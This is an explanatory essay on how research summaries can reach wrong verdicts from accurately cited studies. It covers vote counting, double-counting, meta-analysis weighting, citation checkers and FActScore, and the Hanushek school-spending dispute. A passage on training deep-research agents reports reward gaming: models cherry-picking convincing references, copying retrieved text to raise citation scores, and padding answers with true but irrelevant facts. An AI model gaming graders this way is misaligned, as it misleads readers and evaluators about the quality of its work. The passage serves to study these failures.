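# Wrong conclusions from accurately cited sources: errors in how evidence is combined

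## What a research summary combines, and what checking its citations tests

A research summary combines the results of several studies on one question into an overall statement. Examples include review articles in journals, evidence reports commissioned by governments, and the cited reports that AI "deep research" systems write after searching the web. The combining step is called the synthesis, and the overall statement is called the verdict. An author can report every study correctly and still reach the wrong verdict by counting, weighting, selecting or ordering the results badly. Readers deciding whether to trust a summary usually check whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it, which doesn't test how the results were combined.

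### From a question to a verdict

A systematic review is the most careful kind of research summary. To answer a question such as whether a drug works for back pain, reviewers find, appraise and combine all eligible studies by a stated method. Kolaski, Logan and Ioannidis (2023), in *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, nonetheless describe many published systematic reviews as flawed, biased or uninformative. They also name Cochrane, an international organisation whose handbook sets out the method in detail, as the largest single producer of such reviews in medicine.

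The reviewers first define the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome, and then search databases and registers for eligible studies. The search returns documents, and several documents may describe one study. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021), a widely used checklist for reporting reviews, distinguishes studies from the documents that report them. A single trial can produce a journal article, a conference abstract, a register entry and a later paper on side effects, so reviewers have to trace each document back to its trial.

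Next they extract a result from each study, which can mean choosing among several. A trial may have measured pain on two scales, at two weeks and again at a month. *Summarizing study characteristics and preparing for synthesis* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024) describes a review of self-management courses for osteoarthritis in which the reviewers decided in advance which results to use. They took overall pain where a trial had measured it, pain on walking where it had not, and so on down a list, always at the latest point within the period of interest. Some studies yield no usable number. In the same chapter's worked example, which is partly fictitious, seven studies compared a course with usual care. Six measured short-term pain, but only four reported it fully enough to be combined statistically.

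Reviewers also judge each study's risk of bias, the degree to which flaws in its design or conduct may have distorted its result. Typical flaws in a trial are improper randomisation, patients or assessors knowing who was getting the drug, loss of many patients before the end, and selective reporting of outcomes. Such flaws can push the result above or below the true effect, and it is usually impossible to know by how much in a particular trial, according to *The Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials*. Recruiting more patients does not reduce the distortion if the flaw remains.

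What remains is to weight the results, combine them and word the conclusion.

### The statistics, with three small trials

An effect size measures how large a difference a study found. For pain scores, it could be a mean difference, which is the average improvement in the treated group minus the average improvement in the comparison group. For outcomes that either happen or do not, it is often a risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, so 1 means no difference. A different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different effect size. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation and is smaller in larger studies.

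*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes two hypothetical trials of the same treatment, here called A and B. Both find a mean difference of 3, but the standard error is 2 in A and 1 in B, as it would be if B had about four times as many patients. We can add a third trial, C, which is as small as A and found a mean difference of 0.

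| Trial | Mean difference (points) | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p | Power, if the true difference is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | −0.9 to 6.9 | 0.13 | 32% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.003 | 85% |
| C | 0 | 2 | −3.9 to 3.9 | 1.00 | 32% |

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and gives a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Over many studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind them held. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment did nothing and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Trial B's result is therefore significant and trial A's is not, although both trials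 found the same difference.

Power explains how that can happen. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If the drug really improves pain by 3 points, a trial the size of A will miss that effect about two times in three. A non-significant result from such a trial is therefore weak evidence that the drug does nothing, though people often read it as strong evidence. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these measures were widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

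A meta-analysis combines the studies as a weighted average of their effect sizes. In the common inverse-variance method, each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × Yᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

Here Yᵢ is the effect that study i found and SEᵢ is its standard error. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, that this choice of weights makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Trials A and C each get a weight of 0.25 and trial B gets 1. The pooled effect is (0.75 + 3 + 0) / 1.5, or 2.5 points, compared with a plain average of 2. The pooled standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, about 0.82, which gives an interval from 0.9 to 4.1. On these figures the drug seems to help, but the size of the effect is fairly uncertain.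 This is the fixed-effect version of the method, which suits studies that all estimate one common effect. Random-effects versions allow the true effect to differ between studies and usually spread the weight more evenly.

The same chapter begins with a section headed "Do not start here!" and warns that meta-analyses can "mislead seriously". One reason is that the formula bases weights on standard errors alone, so a badly flawed study gets as much weight as a sound one of equal precision. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give an example from trials of compression stockings on long flights. Stockings reduced swelling by 4.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a very narrow interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The reviewers still rated the certainty of the evidence as low, because the trials had measured swelling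 without blinding and with an unvalidated measure. Their rating system, GRADE, sorts the evidence on each outcome into high, moderate, low or very low certainty.

The certainty rating also affects the wording. In a second example from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics cut the share of children under five on antibiotics who developed diarrhoea from about 22% to about 9%, a risk ratio of 0.41. The certainty was moderate, and the reviewers wrote that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea. For older children, the effect was smaller and the certainty was low, and the reviewers wrote that probiotics "may" decrease diarrhoea.

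### Checking a citation against its source

A source-by-source check compares each cited claim with its source. The checker opens the cited page, looks for the relevant passage and marks the claim as supported or not. A spot-check does the same for a sample of the citations.

Programs now check the citations in AI-written reports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes one that splits a report into sentences and matches each sentence with its citations. It treats a citation at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it. The program then fetches every cited page and scores each pair on whether the link opens, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supports the sentence's specific facts, numbers and dates. A language model makes the second and third judgements, and the researchers calibrated the third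 by reviewing 50 to 100 of the model's decisions by hand.

Other graders use finer categories. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs a model to "check only the supplied claim" and mark it as supported, partly supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient material. Several passages may together support a claim, but the grader must not infer missing premises. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) is stricter. When a sentence cites several sources, the model judges the sentence against each source separately, and each score counts toward the report's average.

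The check's popularity is understandable because each judgement is short and rarely requires knowledge of statistics. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators made 5,856 judgements in 294 hours, about three minutes each. They looked through up to ten web pages per claim, so comparing a sentence with one cited page should usually take less time. Automatic graders reduce the human work further. The check can also be reassuring. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study of American and Dutch family doctors, doctors said that checking a model's references made them feel more secure about its answers.

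Checking whether a source supports a claim is more objective than most judgements about a report, since two people who disagree can both point to the passage, but it is not perfectly objective. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers agreed with a model grader 75% of the time on whether a citation supported its claim. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 81%. Judging whether a claim is correct seems harder. *DeepFact* (2026) had experts with PhD-level training assess claims from AI reports in their own specialties, and they were right on only 60.8% of hidden test claims.

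The errors that this check catches are common. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written financial reports, found that 10 to 20% of claims could not be confirmed from their citations. One report dated the end of a British competition investigation into Amazon to February 2024, but the cited government page gave 3 November. Another stated the price of a company takeover correctly but cited a page that, according to a web archive, had never existed. The check also catches misquotations and wrong figures. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them from the leading laboratories' early-2026 line-up. Nearly all the links worked, but the share of claim-citation pairs that passed the factual test ranged from 24% to 77% across the models. A claim also failed if the page did not mention it or the grader was unsure, so not every failed claim was false.

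Checking citations can miss problems even with single claims. *DEER* (2025) points out that citation checkers typically skip sentences without a citation, and *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that a source can support a false claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health information, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Judging adequacy requires looking at how the study was done, on whom and how recently, while a checker can compare a sentence with the cited passage without considering any of these.

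### Errors in the claim and errors in the synthesis

The wrong date in the Amazon example is an error in a reported claim, and anyone who opens the cited page can find it. An error can also occur in the synthesis, when the author draws a conclusion that the correctly reported results do not support. Checking sources one by one is designed to catch errors in reported claims and generally cannot catch errors in the synthesis. The three small trials are enough to show the main ways a synthesis goes wrong, even when every figure in the table is reported exactly.

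One error is counting or weighting results wrongly. An author might write that only one of three trials found a significant benefit and conclude that the drug probably does not work, although the weighted average is 2.5 points and its interval excludes zero. This is vote counting, which means reaching a verdict by counting studies or estimates by their sign or significance, without weighing effect sizes. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call the version based on significance unacceptable. They add that authors often use it without noticing, in phrases such as "most studies found". In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies each have p = 0.10, so none is significant, but their p-values combine to 0.01.

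A different problem is ignoring overlap between sources, which occurs when they share a study, participants or data. Suppose trial B appeared both as a conference paper and as a journal article, and the author entered it twice. The pooled effect rises to 2.7 and the standard error falls from 0.82 to 0.63, so the evidence looks firmer even though it includes no additional patients. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a trial compares two doses with one placebo group and an author enters both comparisons in full, which counts the placebo group twice. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that such double-counting "increases precision spuriously".

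An author can also ignore the quality of the trials. If trial B had lost half its patients before the final measurement, a careful reviewer would check what the other two show. They give a pooled effect of 1.5 with an interval from −1.3 to 4.3, which is compatible with either a useful drug or a useless one. The reviewer need not discard trial B, and could report both analyses or lower the certainty rating. Stating the pooled effect of 2.5 from all three trials without qualification would hide how much the conclusion depends on one doubtful trial.

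A summary can mislead through emphasis or order without any miscalculation, or even any calculation. The author might open with trial C, describe it at length and mention trial B only in a subordinate clause near the end. McKenzie and Brennan see this risk in any account that describes the evidence study by study, since some findings can gain prominence without good reason. They also note that when such an account doesn't synthesize the results, readers may have to combine them themselves, and may well do so by counting the significant ones.

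## Why accurate citations cannot vouch for the overall verdict

A citation check tests each citation separately, but a verdict depends on all the cited results together. The resulting argument can be written briefly in symbols, and an example with five invented trials shows how wrong a verdict can be even when every citation passes the check.

### The argument in symbols

Suppose a report contains n claims, c₁ to cₙ, and cites one source for each, s₁ to sₙ. From the claims the author draws a verdict:

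V = G(c₁, ..., cₙ)

G is the synthesis, which includes selecting the results to rely on, weighting them and wording the conclusion. A source-by-source check gives each pair of claim and source (cᵢ, sᵢ) a result rᵢ, which is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it does not. The full check produces the list r₁ to rₙ.

A citation check produces a list showing whether each source supports the claim it is cited for. The list doesn't include the overall verdict or the method used to combine the claims. If two reports use the same claims and sources but combine them differently and reach opposite verdicts, the check produces the same list for both, so a reader who has only the list cannot tell which report to believe.

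The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Here the ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so the odds don't change. A careless checker may mark a good citation as bad, but the ratio is still 1 because that mistake is equally likely in either report.

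The list also has no entry for a source that the author left out. Menick and colleagues raised this problem in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which describes GopherCite, a language model they trained to back its answers with quotations. They warn that a cited study can seem convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it.

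A spot-check covers only some of the pairs. If a share p of the citations is bad and a checker draws m of them at random, the probability of drawing at least one bad citation is about

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If a share p of the citations are bad, one random check misses them with probability 1 − p, and m checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. FSIS, the American agency that inspects meat, uses the same formula to plan its sampling, as described in *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). In a report with 60 citations, 6 of them bad, ten checks would find a bad one about 65% of the time and twenty checks about 88% of the time. These figures are slightly too low, because a checker does not draw the same citation twice. The exact formula in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives 68% and 92%. If only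 one of the 60 were bad, ten checks would find it one time in six.

When every citation is accurate, p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for any m. So if the error is in G, a reader who distrusts the report won't find it by checking all 60 citations instead of ten.

### Five trials and two reports

In a hypothetical example, five sound trials of a treatment measure the same outcome on the same scale, where positive numbers mean that treated patients did better. No other trials exist, and all five estimate one common effect.

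| Trial | Mean difference | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | p | Weight (1/SE²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 0.13 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.60 | 0.16 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.08 to 0.78 | 0.11 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.51 | 0.21 | 39.1 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.65 | 0.14 | 27.7 |
| All five | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.10 to 0.43 | 0.0015 | 143.3 |

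No single trial is significant. The inverse-variance average of all five is 0.27, with an interval that lies well above zero.

Two reports describe the same trials. Each gives every trial one sentence, with a citation, that states its mean difference and standard error and says the result was not significant. One report counts the significant results and concludes that the treatment does not work because no trial found a significant effect. The other pools the results and concludes that the trials together show an effect.

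An auditor compares the five sentences with the five papers they cite. All five citations pass in both the counting report and the pooling report, because the sentences are the same. The auditor could also confirm the first half of the counting report's conclusion from the papers, but the second half, introduced by "so", does not follow from it.

The inference fails because the trials were too small. If the true difference were 0.27, the power of the individual trials would range from 23% to 39%, and all five would miss significance about 16% of the time. If the treatment were useless, all five would miss it about 77% of the time. A reader told only that no trial was significant would therefore have some reason to doubt the treatment, since that result is nearly five times as probable if the treatment is useless. But the estimates themselves support the treatment, because they are about 150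 times more probable if the true difference is 0.27 than if it is zero. Choosing 0.27, the value that best fits the data, overstates this support somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain such a large ratio. Reducing each trial to "not significant" discards the fact that all five estimates are positive and close together, and more of this information is lost as small trials accumulate.

Even a cruder method that keeps the direction of each result does better. McKenzie and Brennan accept counting by direction alone when studies report nothing more, and recommend a sign test, which calculates how often the observed split would occur if each direction were equally likely. If five out of five results have the same direction, the p-value is 0.06, which is suggestive but doesn't show the size of the effect.

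The pooled answer depends on the assumptions stated at the start. The assumption of a common effect matters little here, because the five estimates differ by less than chance alone would usually produce. The simplest random-effects method, which Deeks and colleagues attribute to DerSimonian and Laird, therefore gives the same average and interval. The other assumptions matter more. If three further trials had found no effect and gone unpublished, the pooling report could be the wrong one, and the citation check would not reveal that either.

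*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of the trials had found a significant effect, but together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to appreciate the value of streptokinase because most of the trials had not found a significant effect. A summary could have reported all 24 results accurately and still reached the wrong conclusion by counting 19 "negative" trials against five.

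### FActScore and the weight of a verdict

Automatic measures of accuracy can have the same limitation built into their formula. An influential early one is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, designed for long answers from language models. An evaluator first breaks an answer y into a list A of atomic facts, meaning short statements that each carry one piece of information. The evaluator then looks up each fact a in a trusted body of text C, such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that C supports:

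f(y) = Σ I[C supports a] / |A|

The sum runs over every fact in A, I[...] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and |A| is the number of facts. A model's overall score is the average of f over the prompts it answers.

Splitting answers up in this way was necessary because grading whole sentences as right or wrong was too coarse. Each sentence from the ChatGPT of the time contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% and those of Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%.

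Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: whether C supports a fact is beyond debate, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in C neither conflict nor overlap. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but research summaries usually don't. Studies of the same question often disagree and sometimes share data, and deciding how much each should count is most of the work of synthesis. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps the definition and all three assumptions.

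The formula gives the two reports on the five trials the same score. Each trial's sentence contains three atomic facts (the difference, the standard error and the lack of significance), so each report has 15 facts and scores 15/15. If an evaluator added the verdict as a sixteenth fact and correctly rejected the counting report's verdict, that report's score would fall only to 15/16, or 94%. A single mistyped standard error would lower the score just as much, because the formula gives the verdict, which most readers will remember, the same weight as any other fact.

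FActScore was not meant to cover everything about an answer. Min and colleagues caution that it may not suit human-written text containing "intentional or implicit deception", and that an answer can omit something essential even when every fact in it is supported. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that mentions her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she got back into it and became queen. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, also found that FActScore did no better than chance at telling accurate summaries from misleading rearrangements of the same events.

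### Passing as a sign of care

Passing a citation check may still be evidence of an author's good judgment, because people who copy figures correctly probably also tend to weigh them sensibly. The likelihood ratio of 1 applies to two reports with the same claims, but it need not be 1 across all the reports a reader might encounter.

Accurate citations can be evidence for a verdict if careful authors are more likely to cite accurately. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all authors are careful. Careful authors pass a full citation check 90% of the time and reach the right verdict 90% of the time. Careless authors pass 30% of the time and are right 50% of the time. Before any check, a verdict has a 70% chance of being right. After a pass, there is a 75% chance that the author is careful, and the chance that the verdict is right rises to 80%. This worthwhile gain comes entirely from the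 difference in pass rates. If careless authors learn to pass 90% of the time without getting better at synthesis, the chance that a verdict is right stays at 70% after a pass.

Developers now train AI systems to give citations that support their claims. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open research agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Part of the reward was for citations that support their claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts that reward for another agent. A judge model gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for no support.

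Both the builders of these systems and their predecessors recognised the risk of gaming. *WebGPT* (2021), on an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, warns that its training procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that human raters would find convincing. Shao and colleagues mention a cruder trick, copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. Their method generates new grading criteria during training, partly to penalise such tricks.

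In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) rewarded a small Llama model only for the share of its claims that web searches supported. The share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised the supported share to 74.5% and cut the preference rate to 36.9%, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In one early run, the answer to a question about who Leon Wildes was identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

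Training on citations need not make reports worse overall. In the same experiment, when Chen and colleagues rewarded relevance along with accuracy, the supported share was 68.1% and the judge preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. Shao and colleagues likewise used the citation reward to supplement rewards for the content of the report. But none of these experiments tested whether the agents' verdicts followed from their sources, so they don't show how much passing a citation check still reveals about a trained agent's synthesis. It probably reveals less than it would for an author who did not expect to be checked.

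### Bringing the verdict into the check

Another reply is to check the verdict like any other claim. If the concluding sentence cites all five trials, a grader can test it against them. The result depends on how the grader handles several sources at once.

A grader that compares each report's verdict with the trials one at a time could easily favour the wrong report. None of the five trials shows an effect on its own, so the pooling report's verdict would fail five times. The counting report's verdict might well pass, because researchers often describe a non-significant result from a small trial as showing no difference. In one trial that Altman and Bland criticise, researchers compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although they had calculated that they needed 1,800. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, and a summary could quote that conclusion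 accurately even though the confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

Other graders, such as the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC*, read the cited sources together. The argument in symbols does not rule out success for these graders, because they have everything they need to reach their own verdict. But they still have to do the reasoning, and some evidence suggests that language models are worse at this kind of step than at looking up facts.

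Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, built false claims whose individual observations were all accurate. They started from a true claim about a clinical trial report, a table or a chart and mapped how its conclusion followed from individual facts. Then they introduced an error, such as an overgeneralisation, into one of the steps that combined those facts. All eight commercial models they tested rejected these claims less often than ordinary false claims. On the clinical trial reports, GPT-5.4's rejection rate fell from 94% to 89% and Gemini 3.0 Flash's from 87% to 74%.

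Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had overlooked some of the relevant facts by giving them the facts as a list. This produced no consistent improvement, but explaining how the facts fitted together did help. The experiment concerned combinations within one document, which is in some ways easier than combining five separate papers, and newer models may do better. The drop for GPT-5.4 was also modest. Still, the results suggest that giving a grader the right facts does not ensure that it will combine them properly.

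The same point applies to a more thorough check by people. While confirming each citation, a checker could also record the study's sample size and design, which would be useful preparation. Deeks and colleagues note that software can calculate each study's estimate and standard error from the average, the spread and the number of patients in each group. If a paper gives only a 95% confidence interval for a mean difference, dividing its width by 3.92 usually gives the standard error. The checker can use the notes on design to identify which trials deserve less trust.

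But a table of these details is only the input to a synthesis. The five-trial table contains everything needed to refute the counting report, yet the report's author could have printed it in full above the same wrong conclusion. Someone still has to calculate the average and compare it with the verdict, a separate task from checking citations that requires more statistical knowledge. And when a report says that "most studies" found a benefit, McKenzie and Brennan note, readers often cannot tell whether the author counted by direction or by significance.

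An ordinary citation check does cover the verdict in one common situation, when an author takes it from a single published meta-analysis. For instance, an author may write that clot-dissolving drugs reduce deaths after a heart attack by 22% and cite the meta-analysis. Anyone who opens it can confirm that it reports this figure. This is an advantage of summaries that rely on a good systematic review, especially for readers without statistical training.

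When a report takes its verdict from a meta-analysis, a citation check confirms only that the writer copied the verdict faithfully. Whether the verdict is right depends on how the trials in the meta-analysis were selected and weighted. If the report cites two meta-analyses that disagree, the writer has to choose between them or combine them, and a citation check cannot assess that choice.

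## School spending: counting significant results

In the five-trial example, an author counted significant results and missed a real effect. The economist Eric Hanushek examined a much larger body of evidence on whether American schools get better results when they have more money, and researchers have argued for decades about whether he made the same mistake. At first, both sides used largely the same studies and mostly agreed about what each one had found, but they disagreed about how to combine the findings.

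### Hanushek's tallies

The question goes back to the Coleman Report, a 1966 government survey of more than 650,000 students and teachers. Its most noted claim, according to *The Question of School Resources and Student Achievement* (Hedges, Pigott and colleagues, 2016), was that schools affected achievement much less than family background did. Economists followed it with studies called education production functions, which are regressions that relate an outcome, usually test scores, to a school resource such as spending per pupil or class size, while trying to hold family background constant. Each yields an estimate with a standard error and a p-value, as a randomised trial does, but unlike a trial it cannot rule out that better-funded schools differ from others in some way the researchers did not measure.

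In reviews published between 1986 and 1997, Hanushek sorted the estimates from these regressions by sign and by statistical significance. His 1989 review covered 152 estimates of the effect of having more teachers per pupil, which is roughly the same as having smaller classes. He gives the tally in *Money Might Matter Somewhere* (Hanushek, 1994):

| Effect of more teachers per pupil | Number of estimates |
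|---|---|
| Positive and significant | 14 |
| Negative and significant | 13 |
| Positive, not significant | 34 |
| Negative, not significant | 46 |
| Not significant, direction unreported | 45 |

Hanushek concluded that there was "no strong or systematic relationship between school expenditures and student performance". He meant that the vast majority of estimates gave no real confidence that any relationship existed, and that many had the wrong sign.

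This is conventional vote counting. As Bushman and Wang (2009) describe it in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, the reviewer sorts the studies into significantly positive, significantly negative and non-significant ones, and takes the largest group as the result. In the class-size tally, 125 of the 152 estimates were non-significant, so the result was "no effect". Conservative critics of the schools, including the former education secretary William Bennett, championed Hanushek's findings.

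### The exchange of 1994

Larry Hedges, a statistician, reanalysed the studies in the 1989 review with Richard Laine and Rob Greenwald. They used two methods. One was Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of k independent results into a single number:

X² = −2 Σ ln pᵢ

Small p-values make X² large. If no effect existed in any study, X² would follow a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, so a reviewer can calculate the probability of a value at least as large as the one observed. In the earlier example of five studies with p = 0.10, X² is 23.0 and the combined p is about 0.01. Hedges and his co-authors ran the test once for positive effects and once for negative effects. They repeated both tests on several subsets of the data, including one with a single estimate per publication and others without the most extreme estimates.

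Their other method combined effect sizes. They divided each regression coefficient by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how widely students' scores are spread. For spending, this gives the number of standard deviations by which achievement rises with each extra dollar per pupil. They then took the median of these effect sizes. According to *Does Money Matter?*, a news article on the dispute (Viadero, 1994), they found that achievement was strongly related to spending per pupil and teacher experience, and less strongly to class size, teacher education, teacher salaries and facilities. They estimated that 10% more resources would raise achievement by 0.7 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about three quarters of the others.

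Hanushek replied that the combined tests addressed the wrong question. Fisher's method tests whether every effect is zero, so a few strongly positive estimates among a hundred can be enough to reject that hypothesis. He had never denied that some districts use money well. His objection is fair, and it matters for class size. There, the tests rejected both the hypothesis of no positive effects and the hypothesis of no negative effects in every subset tested. Taken literally, this means extra teachers helped in some places and did harm in others. Yet the main summary table looked more favourable because it separated studies that measured teachers per pupil from studies that measured pupils per teacher. Hanushek could see no reason for the split, since the two ratios carry the same information.

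He also complained that his critics had left out some estimates. Fisher's method needs a p-value and a direction, so they had dropped every result described only as "not significant". For several resources this removed 30 to 40% of the evidence, all of it unfavourable to an effect. Hedges, Laine and Greenwald (1994) answered in *Money Does Matter Somewhere* that many of these results were passing remarks about regressions that the original studies had not described. They wrote that the combined tests would still have confirmed their findings for most resources even if they had included these results with the least favourable p-values. They did not explain the split in the class-size results.

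Hanushek's best argument was that the estimated effect was too large to be plausible. He wrote that real spending per pupil had risen by more than 200% in 25 years while performance had stayed level or declined. If each 10% increase in spending raised performance by 0.7 standard deviations, he argued, students should have gained seven standard deviations. His arithmetic is loose, since that gain would follow from a doubling of spending, not a tripling. He also later put the rise between 1970 and 1995 at over 75%. But even a 75% rise would imply a gain of about five standard deviations, and nothing close to that happened. The reanalysis probably got the direction of the effect right but greatly overstated its size.

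By October the two sides sounded closer. Richard Murnane, an economist at Harvard, told Viadero that both could be right. If most districts waste extra money and a minority use it very well, most studies will find no effect, but the average effect will still be positive. Hanushek now described the two analyses as "in complete agreement". Murnane's explanation assumes that the effect of money differs from place to place, but a tally like Hanushek's can also arise when the effect is the same everywhere.

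### Why more studies can make the count worse

Hedges and the statistician Ingram Olkin had shown in 1980 that vote counting can fail even when every study estimates the same real effect. Suppose there are k independent studies, each with power π to detect it. The probability that more than half of them are significant is:

P = Σ C(k, j) πʲ (1 − π)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j studies out of k. The table below shows the results for a power of 0.3, which is about the power of the small trials in the earlier examples. For comparison, the last column gives the chance that a fixed-effect meta-analysis of the same studies is significant, if the studies are equally precise.

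| Number of studies | Chance that most are significant | Chance that the pooled effect is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 1.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.09% | over 99.9% |

When each study has 30% power, the share with significant results settles near 30% as studies accumulate. A reviewer who requires a majority therefore becomes increasingly certain to miss the effect. The same is true at any power below 50%, while above 50% a majority becomes more likely as studies are added. The pooled estimate becomes more precise with every study, whatever the power.

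In 1994 Hanushek argued that this problem arises in circumstances that have little to do with education production functions. Hedges and colleagues replied that the result applies to a wide range of significance tests, including the ones used in those regressions. They also argued that anyone who uses a set of results to draw a conclusion about the true effect is making a statistical inference, even if the method is only a count, and should be able to say how often the method goes wrong.

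A tally of significant results is more informative when compared with the tally that chance would produce. If spending had no effect, about 2.5% of estimates would be significantly positive and 2.5% significantly negative. *The Distribution of School Spending Impacts* (Jackson and Mackevicius, 2021) makes this comparison for the 163 spending results in Hanushek's 2003 review, of which 27% were significantly positive and 7% significantly negative. The 27% is more than ten times what chance would produce, though Hanushek had considered it low and taken it as a sign that money had no consistent effect. Jackson and Mackevicius allow that the older studies may have overstated significance in both directions, but that would not explain why positive results outnumbered negative ones. The 27% is also close to what studies with power of about 0.3 would produce if the relationship were real.

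Low power explains the class-size tally less well, because it accounts for the scarcity of significant results but not for the 13 significantly negative ones. Suppose smaller classes had the same benefit everywhere, just large enough for 9% of estimates to be significantly positive, as in the 1989 review. We would then expect fewer than one of the 152 estimates to be significantly negative. Of the estimates with a known direction, 59 were negative and 48 positive. Either smaller classes do harm in some places or something was wrong with many of the estimates. Alan Krueger, a labour economist, argued for the second explanation.

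### Class size: one vote per estimate or one per study

By 1997 Hanushek's class-size collection had grown to 277 estimates from 59 studies, and each estimate counted equally. *Economic Considerations and Class Size* (Krueger, 2003) shows how much a study's weight under this rule depends on the way researchers present their results. A study that analyses children in grades three to six together supplies one estimate. If the researchers analyse each grade separately, the same data supply four. Splitting each grade into black, white and Hispanic students makes 12, and treating mathematics and reading separately makes 24.

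Two papers by the economists Charles Link and James Mulligan had done this, and together they supplied 48 estimates, or 17% of the total. One used an 8% subsample of the other's data, so its 24 estimates added little independent information. In all, nine studies supplied 123 of the 277 estimates, while 17 studies supplied one each. Over 70% of the 17 single estimates favoured smaller classes, but in the nine studies with the most estimates, negative results outnumbered positive ones.

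Hanushek gave Krueger his data, and Krueger found several mistakes when he compared some of the entries with the original papers. Hanushek had reversed the sign of one study's result. He had also recorded six non-significant estimates from a paper that contained no class-size estimates, and three estimates from an unpublished thesis, although his rule admitted only published results. These are errors in reported claims, which an ordinary source-by-source check can find. Krueger thought that correcting them would weaken Hanushek's conclusion further, but he left them all in place to show how much the conclusion depended on the weights alone.

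| How Krueger weighted the results | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Ratio of all positive to all negative | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each estimate equally, as Hanushek did | 14.8% | 13.4% | 1.07 | 0.500 |
| Each study equally | 25.5% | 10.3% | 1.57 | 0.059 |
| Each study by its journal's citation rate | 34.5% | 6.9% | 1.72 | 0.034 |
| As if each study had supplied one estimate | 33.5% | 8.0% | 2.06 | 0.009 |

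Krueger weighted studies equally by giving each one vote and dividing it among the study's estimates, so each of Link and Mulligan's estimates counted for 1/24 of a vote. Their two papers' combined share of the total weight fell from 17% to about 3%. In the third row, studies count for more if they appeared in journals whose articles other researchers cite often. Krueger admitted that this measure of quality has obvious problems.

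For the last row, he fitted a line across the 59 studies relating the percentage of each kind of result to n, the number of estimates Hanushek took from a study. The line for significantly positive results is 35.7 − 2.16n, so studies with more estimates tended to have a smaller share of them. At n = 1 it gives 33.5%. This adjustment goes further than equal weighting because it allows for a study's first estimate differing systematically from its later ones.

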